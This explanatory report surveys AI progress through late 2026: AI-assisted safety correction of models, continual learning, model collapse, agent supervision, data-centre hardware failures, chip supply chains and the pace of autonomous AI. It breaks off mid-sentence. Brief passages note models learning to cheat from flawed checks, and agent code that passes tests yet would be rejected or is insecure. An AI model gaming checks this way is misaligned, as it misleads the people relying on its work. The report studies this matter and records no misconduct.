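AI can now do some of the work of correcting models. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix safety faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had the full training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's solution needed only about 2,000 training examples, which it built from simple templates and public data. These percentages depend on how well Anthropic's scores capture safety,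 since a fault that nobody had thought to measure would not have affected the scores.

### Teaching a finished model something new

Retraining is difficult because the same weights hold everything a model has learned. Changing them to add one skill can damage others, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce experts' answers, often causes it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, instead use one model in two roles. The "student" sees a question and writes an answer. The "teacher" is the same model with an expert's worked example added to its prompt, and it gives its own probability for each token that the student wrote. In the basic version of the method, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

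average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

over the answers that the student writes. This average is zero when the two agree completely. The student never sees the worked example, so it can match the teacher only by storing the lesson in its weights.

The method needs a good teacher, which is the same model with a suitable example in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% with one. The teacher's predictions were also about twice as close to the original model's as those of a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning, so learning to imitate the teacher should disturb less of what the model has already learned.

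Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn. The model kept its earlier skills when it learned new ones through self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once it started learning the next. Three skills are far fewer than a worker picks up in a year, and self-distillation still needs expert examples.

Facts seem harder to retain than skills. O'Neill and colleagues trained a small model on 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement of it, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Methods similar to Shenfeld and colleagues' scored 27% to 31%, so the success those researchers had with skills may not carry over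 to isolated facts.

Whether the model remembered a fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught it later facts. After training on ten more facts, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first one if the later training was repetitive, and 44% to 48% if it was varied. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about two-thirds of the increase in probability that training had given to the original statement.

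Training on large amounts of ordinary text does much less damage. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six fairly small open-weight models on web pages collected after the models' original training. Five of the six improved on questions about recent news, and five improved on questions about older news. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by no more than one percentage point, probably because only 30% to 40% of the web addresses were new. The rest were pages that had been collected before, so the training repeated old material alongside the new.

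Even when the average improved, some answers got worse. On true-or-false questions about recent news, the model that improved most corrected 25.3% of its answers but changed another 13.1% from right to wrong. Some of these changes were probably lucky or unlucky guesses. Still, a developer can't assume that an update that improves the average leaves existing correct answers intact, so each update needs new tests. In October 2026, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* concluded that methods to reduce forgetting still involve trade-offs between learning new material, keeping old abilities and using extra data or computing.

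### Training on AI-written text

Newly collected web text contains a growing amount of AI output, which raises the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. Rare material disappears first. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a collection mention a certain bird, and a model learns that rate exactly and generates 100 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the bird, in which case the successor cannot learn about it from that text.

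In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that a small language model got worse when each generation was trained on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when 10% of the original human text stayed in the training set.

Developers have no reason to throw away their human text. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of using a model's output to train the next generation: replacing the old data with it, or adding it to the old data. Replacing the data made models steadily worse, while adding to it kept the error within a limit. To see why, suppose each generation only has to estimate an average, and the squared error from one batch of data is 1.

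| Generation | Squared error if it uses only the last model's output | Squared error if it uses all data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

In the middle column, each generation adds a full new error to the previous generation's. In the right-hand column, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, so it adds a hundredth to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It also never falls below 1, because the models' output contains no new information about the true average.

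Checking a model's output can add information that the model lacked, as when a program removes the wrong answers from a model's own solutions to mathematics problems before the model trains on them. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even an imperfect checker could prevent collapse if it was good enough at telling better output from worse. The problem therefore largely disappears when developers keep their human data and check what they add. A bad check can still do harm, because a model trained on cheating solutions that the check accepted will learn to cheat. Checking also can't provide information about recent events, so models still need new information from the world.

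### Supervising agents

As agents do more work, people need more time to read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools that show them what their agents are doing, so they no longer need to read it all.

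Supervision also takes expertise. Anthropic found that its coding agent did more good work for people who understood the subject. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers now value judgment and autonomy more, and that junior positions are a smaller share of its technical hiring. If people acquire that judgment mainly in junior jobs, skilled supervisors could eventually become scarcer.

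Agents seem to need less correction than before. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of employees' most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. This measure could miss errors that neither the user nor the judge noticed.

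### The human share in AI-made results

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software. In September, Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" meant it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people still supervised. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

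In one Anthropic project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored progress on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

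People and Claude divided the work differently on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People posed the problem in 1859, and Alpöge's work with Claude involved months of expert guidance. Claude must have written most of the proof's 17 million lines, since a person writing 1,000 lines a day would need more than 46 years. Software checked each step, but people had to check that the statement being proved was the Riemann hypothesis. It is less clear how many of the main ideas came from Alpöge and how many from Claude. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt, but someone still had to give the model the problem.

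Models may also be getting better at choosing what to try next. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 points where its researchers had chosen badly, and asked several versions of Claude what they would have done. A Claude judge that knew how each session had ended compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. The increase is more informative than the 64% itself, since both models faced the same set of mistakes. The 64% does not show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because the test included only their bad choices.

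## Who keeps the machines running, and where do the parts come from?

People can update and supervise a model only while the machines that run it keep working. In the largest data centres, something breaks every few hours. Staff then need spare parts, some of which come from a supply chain with only one or two companies at key points.

### What breaks in a large cluster

The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). While Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The rate per chip was

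419 / (16,384 × 54/365) = 0.17 interruptions per GPU per year,

or one per GPU roughly every six years. A single fault can stop the whole job because the GPUs exchange results at every step and have to wait for each other.

Two newer reports give comparable figures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, a later Nvidia chip, that several South Korean companies used to train a model in late 2025. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job at Meta. The rate per GPU in the table for the Meta job assumes eight GPUs per server.

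| Cluster | GPUs | Interruptions or failures | Per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 0.17 |
| South Korean cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 0.22 |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.10 |

Meta's rate fell by about 40% between the two jobs. The South Korean rate is the highest, but 17 failures are too few to show that B200s are less reliable.

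Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's later job. GPU memory caused 23% of all interruptions, and devices on the servers' internal connections caused 18%, partly because of a bug in the storage drives' built-in software. Faulty computing circuits in the GPUs caused only 7%, after Meta had fixed some common faults and become quicker to isolate bad chips.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably fail within half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures of all kinds at 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. Restarting took up to 10 of those minutes, so the GPUs would do useful work only 44% of the time. The team therefore divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so the others can keep working while one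 restarts. This raised the useful time to 80%. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have one failure every 50 minutes rather than every 18, so either the larger cluster was less reliable per chip or the two counts include different faults.

### Who finds and repairs the faults

Software now handles most interruptions. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times. That count probably excludes repairs, since software can stop using a server with bad memory but cannot replace the memory. Operators keep spare servers to replace faulty ones. The South Korean cluster had 60 servers for training and three in reserve.

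Automatic recovery can also be faster. On that cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Of 12 series of automatic restarts, 4 succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries. The sample is small, and people may have dealt with the harder cases.

Faults that produce no error message still take a lot of human work. In silent data corruption, a chip calculates a wrong number and keeps running. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's later job, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. The investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, a server had corrupted 32 of the model's two trillion weights.

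Slow machines are also hard to identify. Three of the 63 South Korean servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators took a server out of use, and at least two of the three were slow rather than broken. Another fault, a storage bottleneck, appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, not in tests with two to four. Staff from five organisations had to compare their data to find the cause.

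Even a simple reset can take a long time. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois system used by researchers across the United States. After one memory error, a server was out of service for 19 hours while staff cleared its jobs and reset it. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that hardware failure rates on its own AI systems were 2% to 5% a month and that many of the faults needed repair by the vendor.

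### How long does an accelerator last?

An interruption usually does not mean that a chip has died. Tom's Hardware took the 220 Llama 3 interruptions caused by GPUs and their memory and calculated that about 9% of the chips would fail each year. But Meta was counting stopped jobs, and most memory errors need only a restart, as Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*

Delta's replacement records show a much lower rate. Over 895 days, staff replaced 4 of 448 A100s, or about 0.4% a year. Over 146 days, they replaced 2 of 608 newer H100s, or about 0.8% a year. These figures are probably somewhat low for a busy AI company, because Delta's A100s and H100s were in use only 51% and 41% of the time. They also leave out the testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff removed defective parts.

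Tom's Hardware also reported a claim that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces this claim to an anonymous Google employee, probably speaking in a paid interview, where sounding confident would have helped win more work. The public statements he found suggest that GPUs last longer. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old accelerators still run at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server.

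Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, has one of the longest public records of GPU failures, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Titan's figures to argue that GPUs last 2.8 years on average. Goedecke notes that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of Titan's cabinets survived for three years. If GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average and failed at a constant rate, only 34% would have survived that long. The discrepancy may be because the 2.8-year average covers only GPUs that failed. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links Titan's main types of failure to bad resistors on the circuit boards, so its record may also be a poor guide to other chips.

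Most chips become obsolete well before they fail. Epoch AI looked at five recent chip designs and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use to train a leading AI model. Companies then use the older chips for less demanding work. Zeoli lists three types of GPU that cloud companies retired seven to nine years after launch, for reasons other than chip failure. Many of the individual chips were probably younger, since companies keep buying a type of GPU for some time after its launch.

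The main reason to retire a working chip is that newer ones do more with the same electricity. Goedecke cites a claim that a B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power, or 2.5 times as much per watt. A data centre that can't get more power could therefore sell much more computing by replacing its A100s. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) warns that an old chip can eventually earn less than the cost of its electricity and cooling. The A100 has not reached that point. Zeoli estimates that it rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 to run.

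Investors care how long a chip is assumed to last because a longer life spreads its cost over more years and so raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate these costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the survival of older hardware does not establish whether companies' accounts are correct or whether their investment pays off. That survival is still good evidence of how long chips physically last, which seems to be well over three years with good cooling and maintenance, and perhaps eight or more.

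### Tracing an accelerator back to its materials

Nvidia has 86% of the market for AI accelerators, according to Pirrone and colleagues, but other companies make its chips. The table starts with the finished product and works backwards. The replacement times are rough estimates, except for the fabrication figure.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | most AI accelerators | 2 to 3 years |
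| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, US | nearly all | 3 to 5 years |
| Fabrication | TSMC | about 90% of AI chips | 5 years |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | 10 years or more |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco, Japan | about half | 2 to 4 years |
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, from Spruce Pine, North Carolina | most of the purest grade | 1 to 3 years |
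| Neon gas | Ukrainian plants before 2022, now more widely spread | about half before 2022 | months to 2 years |

The processor goes through about a thousand steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning, which take several months. Packaging then joins it to stacks of memory chips on a base with extremely fine wiring. Pirrone and colleagues report that a new factory for making processors takes five years and more than $20 billion to build. Customers can't easily move a design between TSMC and Samsung because the two companies' most advanced processes differ.

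Estimates of the concentration vary. Pirrone and colleagues put TSMC's share of leading-edge fabrication at 70%, but Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at 92%. TSMC owns almost all of that capacity, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions or dates. The 90% share of AI chips comes from Muldoon and colleagues, who also report that chips for training AI in data centres make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. The same few factories therefore supply many other industries.

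ASML's machines are probably the hardest part of the chip supply chain to replace. They fire a laser at about 50,000 drops of molten tin a second to produce extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the smallest patterns on the wafer. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines use extremely smooth mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss supplies. ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn the idea into a machine that factories could rely on.

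Manufacturers cut the wafers from a large silicon crystal, which they grow from silicon melted in a quartz container. The quartz must be very pure because its impurities would get into the crystal. Neon goes into the lasers of an older kind of lithography machine, which factories still use for the less detailed layers of a chip. Some other raw materials have many more suppliers. Nvidia's tantalum, tin and gold came from 259 companies, according to Muldoon and colleagues.

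Chip production can continue even after a supplier with a large market share shuts down. Russia's invasion closed Ukraine's two main neon plants in 2022, and prices soared, but chip makers used their stocks, recycled gas and found other suppliers. In September 2024 a hurricane closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, which resumed production within weeks. In both cases, people could find substitutes or make repairs before stocks ran out. Nobody could quickly find a substitute for ASML's lithography machines, although the existing ones would keep working as long as its engineers serviced them.

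### Transformers, turbines and line crews

Pirrone and colleagues consider energy a more serious emerging constraint than chips. Part of the problem is that heavy electrical equipment has few manufacturers and long waiting lists:

- Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, took an average of about 128 weeks to arrive in the United States in mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The country imports most of them. Manufacturers build many to order, so a spare from one site may not fit another.
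- GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Buyers who ordered one in 2025 often had to wait until 2029 or later.

Electricity also depends on power-line workers, who work outdoors in all weather. The United States has roughly 120,000 of them, and they typically train for three to four years. When Hurricane Helene cut power to millions of customers in 2024, utilities sent about 50,000 workers from across the country to repair the lines.

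Data centres put new kinds of strain on the grid. During Llama 3's training, tens of thousands of GPUs could pause or restart together, which changed the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts almost at once. Meta described this as a continuing challenge for larger models.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Making chips requires tacit knowledge as well as equipment. This is skill that workers have but nobody has written down, such as recognising from a slight change in a machine's behaviour that a part is wearing out. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that much of the knowledge behind leading chips is tacit, and that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience.

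TSMC's move to Arizona shows how hard this knowledge is to transfer. The company announced its first factory there in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. It already had the process working in Taiwan, could buy the same machines and was spending about $40 billion on the site. Yet in July 2023 its chairman postponed production to 2025, saying Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install the specialised equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan and trained hundreds of American engineers at its Taiwanese factories. Local unions disputed the claim about skills, so the delay may have had other causes too.

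Production at TSMC's Arizona factory began in late 2024, only slightly behind plan. Bloomberg reported that in early trials the share of working chips was about four percentage points higher than at similar factories in Taiwan. So TSMC did transfer its knowledge, largely by relocating people. A year later, Nvidia's most advanced chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Sometimes even the experts do not know which details matter. Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy therefore requires a new factory to reproduce a working one, including details with no known effect. The US government had this problem with Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads. It stopped making the material around 1989 and tried to start again in the 2000s, after most of the experienced staff had left. The first new batches did not work properly. Investigators eventually found that the original process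 had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers did not know this, so they could not have recorded it.

Tacit knowledge is a problem for any newcomer, human or machine, that tries to learn chip-making from documents alone. But factories record a huge amount of sensor data, and software might find patterns in it that engineers have missed. It is uncertain how much of the tacit knowledge is contained in that data.

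### How much of the work is automatic?

In a modern chip factory, software routes vehicles on overhead rails that carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and people rarely touch a wafer. Even so, TSMC had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024, many of them engineers and technicians who keep the machines working and trace the causes of defects.

A large data centre may have only one or two hundred permanent staff, although thousands may work on building it. Since 2018 Google has let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in some of its data centres, though human operators can take over.

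| Place | Mostly automatic | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | assigning jobs, detecting faults, restarting servers, adjusting cooling | swapping servers and cables, fixing pumps and coolant leaks, testing generators |
| Chip factory | moving wafers, running each process step, measuring results | installing and servicing machines, replacing worn parts, investigating new defects |
| Power grid | adjusting generation, cutting off faulty lines | clearing trees, replacing poles and transformers, overhauling turbines |

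The manual jobs mostly involve opening, moving or repairing equipment in places designed for human hands, and robots do little of this work so far.

Some computers can go without that care for years. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder full of nitrogen and sank it off the coast of Scotland. When engineers raised it two years later, six servers had failed. In a comparison group on land, 8 of 135 had failed, a rate about eight times as high. Microsoft thought that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into equipment might explain the difference. However, the servers were not modern AI accelerators, which run much hotter, and their electricity came by cable from a grid that people maintained.

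### If nobody replaced anything

Suppose that nobody replaced any more accelerators, but that power, cooling and networks somehow kept working. If chips fail at a constant rate and last *L* years on average, the share still working after *t* years is

share left = e^(−*t*/*L*).

The table applies this to the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. It uses the 2.8 years from GATE as a pessimistic lifetime and eight years as a more plausible one.

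| Years without replacement | Left with a 2.8-year life | Left with an 8-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% (10.5 million) | 88% (13.2 million) |
| 3 | 34% (5.1 million) | 69% (10.3 million) |
| 5 | 17% (2.5 million) | 54% (8.0 million) |
| 10 | 3% (0.4 million) | 29% (4.3 million) |

Even eight years may be too short, at least at first. At Delta's replacement rate for H100s, 92% of the chips would still work after ten years. But Delta's records cover only a few months of the H100s' lives, and failures could become much more common as the chips age.

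Usable capacity could also fall faster than the number of working chips. If a model needs all eight GPUs in a server, a server with one failed GPU can't run it. Only 37% of servers would still have all eight GPUs working after a year if the average GPU lasts eight years, and 6% if it lasts 2.8 years. A technician could build complete servers from the remaining good parts. Without a technician, software would have to run a smaller model or split the model across several damaged servers, which is slower.

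Power or cooling would probably fail long before most of the chips. A dead chip removes a tiny part of a site's capacity, but a failed power supply or cooling system can stop the whole site. An earlier study of Delta, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), lists eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none of them caused by a GPU. The network caused three, file storage two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one.

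Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but staff were maintaining the cooling equipment throughout. Pumps wear out, filters clog and coolant leaks, and an accelerator without cooling has to shut down within minutes. Backup systems can also fail together. During a heatwave in July 2022, several cooling systems at one of Google's London data centres failed at once, and Google had to switch off some machines.

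When the grid fails, a data centre's batteries typically cover the few minutes that its diesel generators need to start, and the generators often have fuel for only one to three days. After that, the site depends on the grid again, which needs fuel deliveries, control-room staff and repair crews. If the grid failed after a month and the diesel ran out three days later, the data centre would stop with 97% to 99% of its accelerators still in working order.

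## Do unreliability and cost slow the move to autonomous AI?

Long before AI could do without people altogether, companies will have to decide when an agent can do a whole job without someone reviewing it. The case for expecting this to take many years has four premises:

- An agent that works alone has to be far more reliable than one whose work a person checks.
- The last errors are the hardest to remove.
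- Until they are gone, checking uses up much of the time the agent saves.
- Organisations change slowly, even when a technology is ready.

If agents became perfectly reliable tomorrow, only slow-moving organisations would still delay the move to autonomous AI. AI that improves AI would face a separate limit, since even perfect agents would need chips and time to run their experiments.

### Work with and without review

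An agent's errors matter less when a person reads its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to require a minimum level of reliability before letting an agent work unattended, much as regulators certify aircraft. The target in aviation is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Companies seem to build their agents with this in mind. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay that argues for delay, cites research by Pan and colleagues on agents in commercial use. As of February 2026, 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 93% served people rather than other software. Cost or caution, rather than poor reliability, may explain some of the short runs, and newer models may run for longer.

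### How long would the last errors take?

Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in errors to be about as hard as the one before, which is compatible with fast progress. If an agent fails at a constant rate per hour of task length, doubling its time horizon roughly halves its failures on a short job of fixed length. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, failures on such a job would fall tenfold in about a year.

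The table starts from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The last column shows how many jobs the agent would have to complete without failing for a tester to be 95% confident that it had reached the target.

| Target success rate | Time at this pace | Jobs needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 year | 300 |
| 99.9% | 2 years | 3,000 |
| 99.999% | 4 years | 300,000 |

These times are probably too short for many kinds of work, because agents fail some tasks on every attempt and their reliability has risen more slowly than their accuracy. But the calculation shows that even if the last errors are the hardest to remove, removing them could take years rather than decades.

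Checking the results may be the harder part. Software can mark 300,000 programming exercises overnight, but a lawyer who needed an hour to mark each job would need about a year and a half of full-time work to mark 3,000.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers on the reliability study, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They contrast their view with the prediction that AI will soon become an independent superintelligence.

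They separate three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. During diffusion, people start using the products and later reorganise their work around them. Each process moves at its own speed, so rapid invention does not guarantee rapid diffusion. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and points out that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

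Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, retrained workers and changed how they managed production, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool the company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected cases that doctors had already spotted. In a test by outside researchers, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly, and regulators have good reason to insist that they do.

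The theory is hard to test against new models. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the same authors, concedes that their worldview can seem almost tautological. They found it strange that interest in their earlier essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people, because their thesis did not depend on how good that model was. By the same logic, a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not refute the thesis. The thesis would be weaker if organisations were handing important work to AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

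The comparison with electricity has weaknesses. Using a chatbot doesn't require rebuilding a factory, and ChatGPT had 557 million monthly users less than three years after its launch. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start. Companies that develop AI have the expertise, data and authority to change their own methods, so they can avoid much of the usual delay. AI research could therefore speed up even if hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly.

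### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to fix the last errors. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, a US military research agency. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, but the project's successor, Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

Rare events caused much of the delay. American drivers are involved in about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take a thousand cars nearly five years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. One serious failure can also end a business. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended Cruise's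 permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

Once Waymo's driverless taxi service was good enough, it grew quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in spring 2024 to 250,000 a week in spring 2025. Remote staff can still give the cars guidance in confusing situations, so Waymo could remove the driver before it removed every need for human help.

The comparison with self-driving cars fits some AI agents much better than others. Nobody can undo a crash or review each turn of the steering wheel in advance, and expanding to a new city requires cars, depots and usually permits. An agent that treats patients or sends payments faces similar problems. An agent that writes software can run tests before anyone uses its work, and a company can copy it to thousands of servers in minutes.

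### What adoption shows so far

AI use is widespread but still covers a fairly small share of work. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. This figure counts any use, from translation to fully automated work. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected.

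Programmers adopted agents early, so software is a good place to look for how much work checking takes. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a May 2026 study of 100,000 developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff, which found that coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%, so each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before. The agents had no appreciable effect on how much people used apps.

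One reason may be that code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to accept. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests, according to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*. Working code can also be insecure. On a set of 200 programming tasks, the best agent listed in *AI's Reliability Gap* wrote code that worked 72.6% of the time but was secure only 29% of the time.

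The essay concludes that unreliability explains the small gains better than slow reorganisation does, since programmers have already adapted their work. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. People have limited time for new apps, so more code would not necessarily mean more use. A faster programmer may also still have to wait for a designer or a manager.

Evidence on abandoned projects is much weaker. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had dropped most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The survey covered AI projects of all kinds, and companies also abandon many ordinary software projects. The consultancy Gartner forecast in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, but no official body appears to have counted the cancellations so far.

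### Chips and slow experiments

AI research needs computing for experiments as well as labour. An extra million agents would not make a 90-day training run finish sooner, and they would all need chips to test their ideas. Economists can express this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. A common one is:

research speed = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

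Here *C* is computing and *L* is labour, human or AI, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). In the table, computing stays fixed while labour increases.

| How well labour replaces computing | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
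| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Perfectly (σ = ∞) | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, automating every researcher at a company would at most double the speed of its research until the company got more chips. If labour is a moderately good substitute, this limit does not apply.

Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI developers to estimate two reasonable versions of the model. Labour replaced computing easily in one version but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for experiments getting larger as models grow.

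Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues from this that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that the proportions have changed. Staff may be testing ideas in code that they would once have thought through, or much of the extra code may be worth little. One person who replied to Kwa described testing ideas faster but finding good ones about as often as before.

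### Research that tolerates errors

Those on the other side point out that much AI research does not need a reliable agent. An agent trying to write a faster program, like one trying to prove a theorem, needs to succeed only once if a test can identify the successful attempt.

Long projects may not require agents that can complete very long tasks. Cotra argues that a month-long software project can usually be split into shorter pieces, so agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

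The rapid rise in scores on Humanity's First Exam showed that reliability also improves as models get better. *AI's Reliability Gap* argues, however, that such gains depend on exponential growth in computing. It cites an estimate of roughly tenfold growth a year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. If money or electricity runs short, that growth will slow, and progress in reliability could slow too.

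### Measured speed-ups

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

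Most of the available numbers come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results:

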